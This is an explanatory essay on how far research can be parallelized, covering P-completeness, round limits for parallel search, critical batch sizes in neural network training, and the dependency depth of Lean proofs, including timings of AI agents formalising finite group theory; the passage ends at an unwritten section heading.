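Finding the k-core of a network is also P-complete. The k-core is the largest group of nodes that each have at least k links to others in the group. The obvious method repeatedly removes nodes with fewer than k links, and each removal can trigger others in a long chain. An approximate answer can be much easier. Blin and colleagues cite a 1984 result by Anderson and Mayr that an NC method can estimate the largest k for which such a group exists to within a factor slightly above two. No NC method can guarantee a factor below two unless NC equals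 P.

Planning the assembly of a product can also be P-complete. If the connections between the components form a tree, one processor can quickly find a plan with the fewest stages, but *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (Giliberti, Hajiaghayi and Yun, 2026) proved this problem P-complete after it had been open for almost 35 years. The paper also gives an NC method for finding near-optimal plans. For 65,536 components, the method's plan has at most four more stages than the best plan, which has at least 16. The method's running time grows as (log₂ n)⁴, which equals n at this size, so membership in NC guarantees a large speedup only for sufficiently large inputs.

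P-completeness doesn't rule out large speedups. A method that reduced a million steps to a thousand would be very useful, but it would not put the problem in NC if its time grew as the square root of n. Blin and colleagues report that nobody knows whether the circuit value problem has any polynomial speedup with polynomially many processors.

### Whether NC differs from P

Computer scientists often call P-complete problems "inherently serial". The description depends on the conjecture that NC and P are different classes, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis, a proposal about machine learning, relies on a similar assumption. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn, so the NC versus P question could also be settled soon. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list dated 7 October, contains 40 groups of theoretical computer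 science results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none decides whether NC equals P. In November, Blin and colleagues still treated the hardness of circuit evaluation as an assumption.

Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that certain sums of exponentially many terms have no small algebraic circuits. The proof doesn't establish the corresponding statement for logic circuits, which Fortnow explains would concern span: small circuits of depth about (log n)² could not solve certain counting problems. Those problems appear to be much harder than anything in P, so a proof that NC differs from P may also need new methods.

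Experts disagree about how soon such methods will arrive. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect to live to see one. But P versus NP is a separate question, and P ≠ NP would not imply that NC differs from P. Expert consensus has also been wrong about similar matters. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with matrix size, was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

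### Limits proved for restricted methods

Some limits on span have been proved without relying on conjectures, but only for restricted kinds of computation. One concerns parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of n bits is odd. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that AND, OR and NOT circuits of any fixed depth, and therefore constant span, need exponentially many gates to compute parity. At depth d, the exponent grows at least in proportion to n^(1/(d−1)), which is n at depth two and the square root of n at depth three. If the depth can grow with log n, polynomially many gates are enough, so parity can still be computed with a short span.

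Other proofs apply only to circuits without NOT gates. *On Positive Computation* (2026) cites a proof that such circuits need more than logarithmic depth to decide whether a network is connected.

Limited communication can also force a computation to take many rounds. In one standard model, each of a network's n nodes is a computer that can send only a very short message to each neighbour per round. Blin and colleagues proved that finding the largest k with a non-empty k-core then takes at least about √n rounds, even in networks that a message can cross in about log n rounds. The proof relies on the limit on message size, so it doesn't apply to processors that share memory.

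Giliberti and colleagues studied machines with much larger memories and found a method that makes the best assembly plan in a constant number of rounds, even for the trees used to prove the problem P-complete. Their model counts only rounds of communication, not each machine's own computation, so a method with few rounds can still have a long span. Such a method would help a team that loses most of its time to communication.

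### What carries over to research

The record of a research project shows which tasks people did and which results they waited for. The longest chain of dependent tasks in that record is an upper estimate of the span the project needed, because a different approach might have avoided some of the waiting. Suppose a laboratory adjusts five settings one at a time, trying four values of each and keeping the best before moving on. This takes 20 runs in five rounds. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs but only one round, so the five-round chain was avoidable, though it saved work.

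Some chains can't be shortened this way. Speculation requires a list of possible results, and researchers often can't write one, particularly when the result is a new idea. Reorganising the tasks also doesn't make any single task faster, so a two-year durability test still takes two years.

No theorem sorts research problems into serial and parallel ones. NC and P-completeness describe families of precisely stated problems whose inputs can grow without limit, whereas a research programme is a single job that nobody can fully specify in advance. Even if part of the programme involves a P-complete problem, the instances that arise may be easy to parallelise. Complexity theory therefore can't show that a research programme needs a long chain of dependent steps. A firm lower bound on its span requires evidence about the programme itself, such as a slow physical test that every workable plan must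 include.

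## How much a search gains from many simultaneous experiments

In much research, the results of one experiment help decide which experiment to run next. A large team can choose different experiments than a small team would, so the dependency graph of the search can change with the size of the team. A convenient measure of span is then the number of rounds, where a round is a batch of experiments that the team chooses before it knows any of their results. If every experiment takes a week, a search that needs ten rounds takes at least ten weeks, however many experiments each round contains.

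### Ordered and unrelated candidates

Suppose the latest version of a program has a fault, and one of the last million changes introduced it. Programmers can test the program as it stood after any of these changes. If the test fails, the fault came from that change or an earlier one, and if it passes, from a later one. A lone tester starts in the middle, which halves the number of candidates, and repeats this until one is left. P testers can instead run P evenly spaced tests at once. These divide the candidates into P + 1 groups, and the results show which group contains the faulty change. For N candidates, the number of rounds is

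log N / log(P + 1)

rounded up. No other choice of tests guarantees fewer rounds, because P tests on an ordered list have only P + 1 possible sets of results.

Suppose a chemist has a million compounds, exactly one of which works, and testing one reveals nothing about the others. P testers can then rule out only P compounds per round.

| Testers | Most rounds needed, ordered changes | Most rounds needed, unrelated compounds |
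|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 999,999 |
| 31 | 4 | 32,259 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,001 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 1 |

For the compounds, P testers are P times as fast as one. For the ordered changes, 31 testers are only five times as fast, and 999 are ten times as fast. Doubling the number of testers adds only about one to the speedup. In each round, the 31 testers speculatively run every test that a lone tester might need over the next five rounds.

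A high speedup doesn't mean that a search is efficient. With 999 testers, the chemist gets a speedup of 999 but still needs 1,001 rounds, while the programmers need two. The compounds are easy to divide among the testers because no result helps anyone choose the next test.

### Lower limits on the number of rounds

Theorists have studied how many rounds other kinds of search need when each round can contain polynomially many queries. The answers differ greatly.

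One kind of search adjusts d numerical settings to minimize some quantity. Each query gives the quantity's value at one point and its gradient, the direction and steepness of the slope there. In the standard version, the settings lie in a ball of radius one, and the quantity changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The quantity is also convex, so it has no false minima where a search could get stuck. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill, gets within ε of the minimum after about 1/ε² successive queries.

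Arkadi Nemirovski began the study of parallel queries in 1994, with settings in a cube instead of a ball. According to *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), he proved that polynomially many queries per round cannot make the number of rounds polylogarithmic. A search with one query per round needs about d ln(1/ε) rounds. Nemirovski conjectured that K queries per round reduce this by at most a factor of about ln K, which would be the same kind of gain as for the ordered changes.

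For the ball, *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) proved that parallel queries give no significant improvement over gradient descent up to about √d rounds. For any algorithm with polynomially many queries per round, and any N up to about √(d/log³ d), there is a cost function whose value at every point queried in N rounds is, with high probability, at least 1/(4√N) above its minimum. Within that range, reaching an error of ε takes at least 1/(16ε²) rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many.

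The proof builds a function that hides N random, mutually perpendicular directions, which a search must find to get close to the minimum. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any point chosen without knowing it, and with high probability this holds for polynomially many points at once. The function gives each direction a slightly larger handicap than the one before, so a query that isn't aligned with any unknown direction can reveal only the first unknown one. Each round therefore uncovers at most one new direction, however many queries it contains. Nemirovski's construction uses this argument alone and works up to about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck and colleagues extended it to √d by adding a second function that conceals the directions except near the centre of the ball.

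Parallel queries do help beyond √d rounds, but they require far more total work. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that takes about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. With a million settings (d) and an error of 0.001 (ε), and ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes 10,000 rounds, a hundredth of the million that gradient descent takes. The total number of queries rises from a million to about 10¹⁶, which is ten billion times as much work.

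The gain from parallel queries depends heavily on the number of settings. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) studies the search for nearly flat points of functions that may have several minima. With enough settings, polynomially many queries per round do not improve on the standard rate. When there is only one setting, all the points lie in order on a line, so a logarithmic number of rounds is enough, and parallel queries reduce that number further.

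Even when trials are noisy, a team can find the best of several options, such as the treatment that cures the most patients, in one round if it can run enough trials of every option to tell them apart. Further rounds save work. Suppose 100 trials are enough to rule out a poor option, but comparing good options takes 10,000 trials each. With 1,000 options, ten of them good, a single round takes 10 million trials. Two rounds take 200,000, because the team can give every option 100 trials and then give only the ten good ones 10,000 each.

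*Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) studied this problem for K searchers who share their results only between rounds. According to *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization* (2023), it showed that O(log K) rounds are enough for an almost optimal probability of error. By this bound, a million searchers need about twice as many rounds as a thousand. These searchers have more freedom than those in the other results, because each can use the outcomes of earlier trials to choose its next one within a round.

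A third problem is to choose k items out of n when each addition helps less as the selection grows. For example, when someone places k air-quality sensors, a new sensor adds little where others already cover the area. The obvious method adds the most useful remaining item each time, which takes k rounds. Balkanski and Singer's method, from *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (2018), gets arbitrarily close to a third of the best possible value in O(log n) rounds, according to *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018). They also showed that no method with polynomially many queries per round can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value in substantially fewer rounds.

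Better selections are possible in a similar number of rounds. Ene and Nguyễn's *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time* (2018) gives a method that gets within ε of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value in O(log n/ε²) rounds. Earlier methods with this guarantee needed about n rounds. But Li, Liu and Vondrák proved in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* that the number of rounds becomes polynomial in n as the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, so the last small improvement in quality requires many more rounds.

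These limits apply only when the number of queries is polynomial. With unlimited queries, a team could test every selection in one round, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten items from a hundred.

### Batch size and training steps

Training a neural network is a search that researchers have measured at many levels of parallelism. In each step, a program computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of the model's errors) on a batch of examples, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Processors can work on all the examples in a batch at once, but each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. The number of steps therefore corresponds to the span, and the total number of examples processed corresponds to the work.

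Larger batches can replace many sequential training steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how engineers cut the time to train an image classifier from 29 hours to one by using 256 processors instead of 8 and batches of 8,192 images instead of 256. Training took 32 times fewer steps and reached the same accuracy.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why such gains run out. The gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, and averaging over more examples makes it more accurate. Once the batch is large, two different batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch again barely improves the step. For a batch of B examples, the model predicts that reaching a given loss takes

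S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B) steps

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit) examples

where S_min is the number of steps with unlimited batches, E_min is the number of examples with very small ones, and B_crit = E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. Moving the 1 to the left-hand side in each formula and multiplying the two gives the trade-off

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

| Batch size relative to the critical one | Steps relative to the minimum | Examples relative to the minimum |
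|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch ten times larger saves less than half the steps and uses more than five times as many examples.

Substituting the definition of B_crit into the first formula gives S = E_min/B + S_min, which has the same form as the looser version of Brent's bound, T₁/P + T∞. The batch size takes the place of the number of workers, and the critical batch size corresponds to the average parallelism. Surplus workers in training process examples that add almost nothing, whereas in a greedy schedule they are idle for part of the time.

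Like the span, S_min depends on the method. It comes from fitting a curve to training runs with one model and one target loss.

McCandlish and colleagues also proposed estimating the critical batch size during training from the gradient noise scale, which takes little compute to measure. This scale is the total variance of the gradients from single examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In eight tasks, it predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude. That size ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of game moments for a program that played Dota 2.

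### Measurements since 2025

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the 2018 curve fits language models well except at very small batch sizes. The critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and did not depend on model size. Since S_min equals the minimum number of tokens divided by the critical batch size, it also grows roughly as the square root. With a hundred times as much text, batches can be about ten times as large, but training also needs about ten times as many steps.

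The noise scale has turned out to be less reliable than the curve. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly by training saved copies of a partly trained model for two billion more tokens at several batch sizes, then finding the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Starting with a small batch and doubling it twice let a model with a billion parameters reach a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. Across 433 training runs, *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise scale tended to be too low for models that generate text or images and too high for image classification.

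The 2018 formula also implies that a batch of one makes the best use of data, which isn't true in practice. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied a common schedule that keeps the size of the adjustments constant for most of the run. At first, small batches reached a given loss with less data, but for lower losses the order reversed. Each target loss had a minimum batch size, below which training could not reach it. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a formula that allows for this:

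loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other symbols are constants to fit. Increasing the batch size reduces only the term that contains M. Even with an unlimited batch size, the last term sets a minimum number of steps for any target loss. The formula predicts the best batch size well, but it predicts the loss poorly for very small and very large amounts of data.

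A better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, can make larger batches useful. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual optimiser, AdamW, with two newer ones on models with up to 72 billion parameters. The newer optimisers still used data efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW did worse. Developers already use batches of this order. According to *LIBRA* (2026), batches grew during training from 4 million to 16 million tokens for Llama 3, and from 16 million to 128 million for MiniMax-01.

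Large batches help less when unique text is scarce and a model has to read it many times, because the noise from small batches seems to protect against overfitting. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a billion tokens and got the best results with batches of only 0.26 million tokens. Batches eight times as large gave a clearly worse model, even with the other settings retuned. Min estimates that getting nearly the best result from a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years of successive steps. Larger batches are still the better choice under a tight deadline, but the model will be worse than it could have been with more time.

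In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own attempts at a task. Li and colleagues at Tencent trained a language model on mathematics with batches of 64 to 4,096 problems. Up to 1,024 problems, the model learned about as much from each attempt whatever the batch size, so doubling the batch halved the number of steps. This no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096. The gain also depended on making each adjustment to the model larger to suit the batch. Otherwise, doubling the batch saved only about a sixth of the steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with larger batches learn more slowly at first but reach a higher final level.

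### Which kind of search research resembles

Research includes all of these kinds of search. Screening compounds is close to testing unrelated candidates, and tracing a fault is close to searching an ordered list. Developing a new method is more like optimising many settings, because researchers learn from each version what to change in the next, and there are far too many possible changes to try them all.

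With enough testers, screening and fault-tracing shrink to a few rounds. A very large team therefore probably spends most of its time on work in which each design depends on the faults of the one before.

The theorem on optimisation doesn't prove that research behaves this way, because it concerns functions that mathematicians built to reveal as little as possible, and real problems often reveal more. Researchers can use a good theory to identify the few settings that matter, leaving far fewer dimensions to search. Neural network training is perhaps a fairer guide, since it has billions of settings and still allows very large batches, although the minimum number of steps remains large.

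To help decide the matter, several teams could work on the same problem from the same starting point, some running ten experiments per round and others a hundred, until they reached a fixed result. If the candidates are effectively unrelated, the larger batches should cut the number of rounds to a tenth. If the problem resembles an ordered list, they should cut it to about half, and in the worst case for optimisation they should hardly reduce it at all. By testing more batch sizes, the organisers could fit McCandlish and colleagues' curve and estimate a critical batch size and a minimum number of rounds for that problem. Human teams are too expensive for many repetitions, and they remember what they have already found. AI agents can start afresh each time, so a practical first test would be to give them machine-learning problems with short experiments.

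## The depth of mathematical proofs

Researchers seldom record which earlier results each piece of their work depended on, but formal mathematics is an exception. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language, has to look up every earlier result that a proof uses. The checking therefore yields a complete dependency graph, and anyone can compute the graph's depth.

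### How Lean records what a proof uses

Lean is a proof assistant, and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, consists of declarations, most of which are theorems or definitions. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) defines a declaration as a name, a type and a term. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the term is the full proof, which Lean generates from the shorter script the author wrote. One declaration depends directly on another if the other's name occurs in its type or term. Lean processes declarations in order and forbids references to later ones, so the graph of these dependencies has no loops, apart from a few technical exceptions.

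*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that no natural number is less than itself. The proof uses one earlier theorem, that n + 1 is never at most n. Lean also automatically records two dependencies that a mathematician wouldn't think to mention, one for the "<" sign and one for the fact that natural numbers have an ordering. Lean added 74.2% of the dependencies in Mathlib's graph this way, so a long chain of dependencies may include technical steps as well as mathematical ones.

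The depth follows from the same longest-path procedure as in the eight-task project, except that every declaration counts as one step.

### Mathlib's depth

Li and colleagues analysed the version of Mathlib from 2 February 2026, which has 308,129 declarations in 7,563 files, with 8.4 million dependencies between declarations. The declarations fall into 84 layers, so the longest chain contains 84 of them. The files also form a graph, because they import one another. Its longest chain has 154 files, connected by 153 imports. The chain starts at a theorem about prime numbers, runs through measure theory, topology and logic, and ends at a small utility that checks how contributors organise the code.

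The files form a longer chain than the declarations inside them because an import brings in a whole file. If a theorem in file A uses a lemma in file B, and a different lemma in file B uses a definition in file C, then the three files form a chain, but no three declarations do. Such cases are common, because the median import uses only 1.6% of the declarations in the imported file.

The figure of 84 is uncertain, because *Compression is all you need* (2026) reports a maximum depth of about 300 for a version of Mathlib from October 2025. The library is unlikely to have become so much shallower in under four months. More plausibly, the two graphs contain different declarations. The October graph has 463,661 nodes, while Li and colleagues include 308,129 of the 499,732 named items they found in Lean's records. Leaving out an item cuts every chain that passes through it, and many of the missing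 items may be small steps that Lean generated itself.

### How much faster many processors can check Mathlib

Li and colleagues also report a critical path of 161 files for compiling the library, which is when Lean checks the proofs. They give the largest possible speedup as 7,563/161 ≈ 22.4, but the division gives about 47.

The figure of 22.4 most likely comes from compilation times. The paper defines the critical path as the chain of files that takes the most seconds to compile. The average parallelism, T₁/T∞, is the total compilation time divided by the time along that path. Dividing the total number of files by the number on the path instead assumes that all files take equally long. If 22.4 is the ratio of times, files on the critical path take on average about 2.1 times as long to compile as files overall, which is plausible.

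The figure of 161 is also puzzling, because a graph with 154 layers can't contain a chain of 161 files. The paper lists 47,201 imports for its compilation graph and 23,570 for its file graph, so the two graphs probably came from different extractions.

A measured build gives some support to the lower speedup. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, a set of slides from April 2026 (Ullrich, 2026), reports that a server built Mathlib's more than 9,000 files in nine and a half minutes, with about 23 processor cores busy on average. If that processor time is the work, the speedup was about 23 and the average parallelism was at least that high. That speedup is close to 22.4, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the library had grown and Lean can now process several proofs in the same file at once. An older presentation from the Lean project describes a system that processed each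 file one declaration at a time. The newer system can therefore have a shorter span for the same mathematics.

### Why a smaller project can be deeper

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is one of the longest in mathematics, spread over hundreds of papers and books by about a hundred mathematicians. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise several of its major parts in Lean. The agents produced more than 994,000 lines in about seven months. The furthest result they reached, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, depends on 30,298 of the project's own declarations and about 44,600 from Mathlib.

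The theorem has a depth of 458 if we count only the project's declarations, so its longest dependency chain contains 459 declarations. The median depth across the project is only 2, and 29.4% of the declarations use nothing else from the project. Only one declaration in twenty is deeper than 169.

| Graph | Nodes | Nodes on the longest chain | Nodes divided by chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib declarations, Li and colleagues | 308,129 | 84 | 3,668 |
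| Mathlib declarations, *Compression is all you need* | 463,661 | about 300 | about 1,500 |
| Mathlib files, Li and colleagues | 7,563 | 154 | 49 |
| Bender–Suzuki theorem, Nie and colleagues | 30,298 | 459 | 66 |

The last column would be the average parallelism if every node took equally long.

At each depth from 342 to 360, the Bender–Suzuki graph has exactly one declaration. This proves that the 19 declarations form a single chain, although Nie and colleagues write that it doesn't prove this on its own. The declaration at depth 360 must directly use one at depth 359, or its own depth would be different, and there is only one at that depth. The same holds at each depth down to 343. If all declarations took equally long and agents started each one as early as possible, only one agent would be working during these 19 steps.

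The project has a tenth as many declarations as Mathlib but is deeper, partly because the two have different aims. Mathlib covers many subjects side by side, and 44.8% of its theorems are not used again within the library. Adding another subject makes the library wider but not necessarily deeper. The agents instead built one long argument, in which each major theorem prepares for the next.

The other reason is that the agents cut their proofs into small pieces. When a proof is too hard for one agent, another splits it into helper lemmas, each of which can add a step to the chain. The Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every finite group of odd order is solvable, shows how much the number of pieces can vary. A human team had already formalised it in 40,549 lines of Rocq, a proof assistant. The agents' version has 626,021 lines and, for one section of the source, eighty times as many declarations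 as the human version. The two versions also use different languages and libraries, and the agents replaced one of the major steps with a different theorem.

Depth is a property of a particular written proof, not of the theorem. Park (2026) makes this point in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* and proposes specifying the proof, the level of detail and the results taken for granted before measuring depth. For example, merging a chain of ten lemmas into one long proof reduces the depth by nine but saves no time.

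Finding the span requires timings, because a chain of 459 declarations could take 19 days at an hour each or 15 months at a day each. Real durations vary widely, from about eight minutes for the agents' shortest runs in one experiment to more than nine days for the longest run in the whole project.

### Ten provers compared with one

Nie and colleagues timed the agents on Glauberman's Z* theorem, another result about finite groups. They supplied correct Lean versions of all the definitions and theorem statements, so the agents only had to find the proofs. In one run the agents worked on the theorems one after another, and in the other up to ten provers worked at once. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

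| | Sequential | Up to ten provers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 51.4 hours | 12.3 hours | 4.2 times as fast |
| All tokens | 2.09 billion | 3.04 billion | +45.7% |
| Output tokens | 7.6 million | 9.1 million | +18.7% |

If both runs involved the same work and the ten provers followed a greedy schedule, the span was at least (10 × 12.3 − 51.4)/9, or about 8.0 hours, by Brent's bound, and at most 12.3 hours by the span law. No number of provers could then have been more than 6.5 times as fast as one, and the limit might be as low as the 4.2-fold speedup that ten provers achieved.

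But the ten provers used more tokens, so they probably did more work, likely because they had to discover some of the same things separately. In another of Nie and colleagues' experiments, an agent proved 21 theorems in a row, either in one continuous session or in a fresh session for each. The continuous session took about a quarter less time and used 18% fewer tokens, because the agent kept the notation and useful lemmas it had already worked out. Parallel provers miss some of this benefit.

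Nobody knows how many extra hours of work the extra tokens represent. Nearly all the tokens are text that the model read, much of it presumably the same text again at each turn. Output tokens may follow working time more closely, although the provers also spent time waiting for Lean to compile. Trying both figures shows how much the answer depends on this:

| Extra work with ten provers | Work (hours) | Minimum span from Brent's bound (hours) | Largest possible speedup over the sequential run |
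|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 18.7% | 61.0 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 45.7% | 74.9 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The extra work lowers the minimum span because, if the provers were busier than they seemed, they spent less of the 12.3 hours idle, which leaves less idle time to attribute to a long chain.

The longest prover run, which took 7.6 hours, gives another limit. If the prover was working throughout and nobody could have divided its task, the span was at least 7.6 hours, and the largest possible speedup was 6.8. Unlike Brent's bound, this limit applies even if the schedule wasn't greedy. That is a real possibility, because the system handles theorems in batches, usually one section of a book at a time, and a prover that waits for its batch to finish may be idle while other theorems are ready.

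Together, these limits suggest that an unlimited number of provers would have been between 4.2 and 6.8 times as fast as one. This result comes from one theorem, with one run of each kind. Agents don't take the same time on every attempt, and ten provers compiling on the same server may have slowed each other down.

One long proof that started late could account for the whole delay, so the timings don't establish that the provers lost time waiting for one another's lemmas. If the proofs were independent and the longest took 7.6 hours, Brent's bound with 18.7% extra work would still allow a greedy schedule to take up to 12.9 hours.

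The 7.6 hours also depend on how each prover works. After a prover splits a hard proof into helper lemmas, it proves them one at a time. Other provers could take some of these lemmas, since a lemma's statement is fixed as soon as it enters the plan.

### Proving every lemma at the same time

A proof can be written once the lemmas it uses have been stated, even if they haven't been proved. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and other people can then use the theorem as if it were proved. Suppose a theorem depends on a lemma, which depends on another lemma, and each proof takes a week. Proving them one after another takes three weeks, but if all three statements are known at the start, three people can finish in one week.

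With enough people, the time to prove a whole theory then depends on its longest single proof. But somebody has to write the statements first, and their order is constrained because a statement can only use concepts that are already defined. In Mathlib, the longest chain of ordinary definitions, each unfolding into an earlier one, has 60 steps, though the median is 7. The definitions with the longest chains all belong to measure theory.

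Li and colleagues sorted Mathlib's arrows by where the reference occurs: 8.1% come only from statements, 43.9% only from proofs, and 48.0% from both. Once the statements and definitions exist, no arrow delays a proof. The proof-only arrows don't delay the writing of theorem statements either, so for a theorem they show what the finished proof relies on but impose no order on the work. The 43.9% figure slightly overstates the share of arrows that impose no order, because the paper treats the body of a definition as its "proof", and other statements may rely on that body.

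*Technical Report*, an online reconstruction of the study, used a different extraction tool on a later version of Mathlib and nine other projects. It found 33% for statements only, 41% for proofs only and 26% for both. The split between "statements only" and "both" evidently depends on the tool, but the proof-only share hardly changed. These percentages aren't enough to calculate how much shorter the longest chain would be without the proof-only arrows that start at theorems. That would require deleting those arrows and computing the depth of the remaining graph. The published data don't mark them, so someone would first have to extract them from Lean again.

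Lean itself uses the separation. Under its newer module system, a file exposes the statements of its theorems to other files, but not the proofs. So, according to Ullrich, changing a proof no longer makes Lean recheck the files that use the theorem. A possible next step is to let those files start compiling as soon as the statements they need are ready, before Lean has checked the proofs.

Human teams use the same idea in blueprints. A blueprint is a detailed plan of a formalisation, in which mathematicians write the lemmas in ordinary mathematical language and mark what each one depends on. Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint turns these marks into a graph that shows the team's progress. As Park notes, authors can declare a statement's dependencies separately from those of its proof, so contributors can see which lemmas they could prove now even though earlier ones are still unproved.

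In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a recent research theorem in Lean, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists worked from a shared blueprint. They completed roughly 90,000 lines in 18 months. The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem also uses a blueprint. Blueprints are much coarser than Lean's own graph. For one small group of lemmas about lists, Li and colleagues show a blueprint with four nodes and a compiled graph with seven.

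### Rearranging a finished proof

A blueprint could in principle treat every line of a proof as a lemma. For propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "not" and "implies", this idea leads to a general method for making proofs shallow.

A Frege proof in propositional logic is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A typical rule gives B from A and "A implies B". If each line needs the one before it, a proof with k lines has depth k. Any such proof can be rearranged so that its depth grows only in proportion to log k.

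The construction uses a tree like the one that combines the rules of a savings account. Let Cᵢ be the statement that the first i lines of a k-line proof are all true. For every i, there is a short proof that Cᵢ₋₁ implies Cᵢ, because line i is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a single rule. None of these short proofs depends on another, so k people could write them at once. Neighboring implications are then combined in pairs. For example, the implications from C₀ to C₁ and from C₁ to C₂ give one from C₀ to C₂. With 1,024 lines, ten rounds of combining lead from C₀, which assumes nothing, to C₁₀₂₄, which includes the theorem. The short proofs add a number of steps proportional to log k, because the lines each one uses have to be extracted from a long list.

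However, the new proof is much longer. Cᵢ contains the first i lines in full, so one line of the new proof can be as long as the entire original. Ignoring constants, the new proof has about k log₂ k such lines, so it can be about k log₂ k times as long as the original. For an original with 1,024 lines, that is a factor of roughly 10,000.

This doesn't help anyone find a proof, because nobody can write Cᵢ without knowing the first i lines. It isn't needed for checking either. A computer that has the finished list can check all the lines at the same time, each against the earlier ones, and then only has to confirm that every check succeeded.

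A circuit of logic gates has a similar shape, but no comparable method is known for it. A finished proof already contains all of its intermediate statements, whereas a gate's output is unknown until its inputs arrive. Searching for a proof is more like evaluating a circuit, because the intermediate statements are not yet known.

### Dependencies that appear during the work

Nie and colleagues' project shows how incomplete an initial plan can be. A human collaborator gave the agents three books to formalise, but the agents found that they also needed results from twelve other books and papers, which supplied 65.6% of the 1,037 pages they consulted. When an agent found that a result was missing, it suspended its task until the system had formalised that result, which could in turn require others. Extra agents can't start on a missing result until somebody notices that it is missing. The experiment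 with ten provers didn't include this delay, because Nie and colleagues had supplied every statement in advance.

Statements can also be wrong. When translating one theorem from a book by Thomas Peterfalvi, an agent included the conclusions among the assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The mistake went unnoticed until another agent tried to use the theorem and couldn't satisfy its assumptions. Careful checking beforehand doesn't catch everything, as reviewers missed this mistake even though they had sent back 11 of the 14 sections in that part of the book at least once.

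Working from an unproved statement is a form of speculation, because the team may have to redo the proofs that rely on it if it turns out to be false or useless. Agents changed only 284 of the 10,417 declarations in the sections that needed such repairs, but 110 of these changes were in the section of Peterfalvi's book that also contains the stretch with one declaration per level. The system paused all other formalisation during each repair, so even a few repairs could delay the whole project.

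The finished graph doesn't show abandoned attempts either. A prover drops a helper lemma that it judges false or can't find a way to prove, then tries another plan. A chain of failed plans can take longer than any chain in the final proof. Discovery can also be faster than the final graph suggests, because a mathematician may guess a useful lemma and derive the main theorem from it while others are still trying to prove the lemma. The number of successive steps needed to find a proof can therefore be larger or smaller than the depth of the finished proof.

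Records of the work itself are more informative. The agents used 64 billion tokens in total, and the longest single run used 3.5 billion of them over 9.17 days. If tokens fairly measure working time and that run could not have been divided, the average parallelism was at most about 18, compared with the 66 that comes from counting declarations. The true limit may be higher, since long runs probably use more tokens per hour as the model rereads more text. But the estimate also ignores everything the longest run had to wait for, which would lower the limit. A log of when each agent stopped for a missing result, and when that result arrived, would let us add up the durations along the whole chain.

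## The critical path in a language model's reasoning

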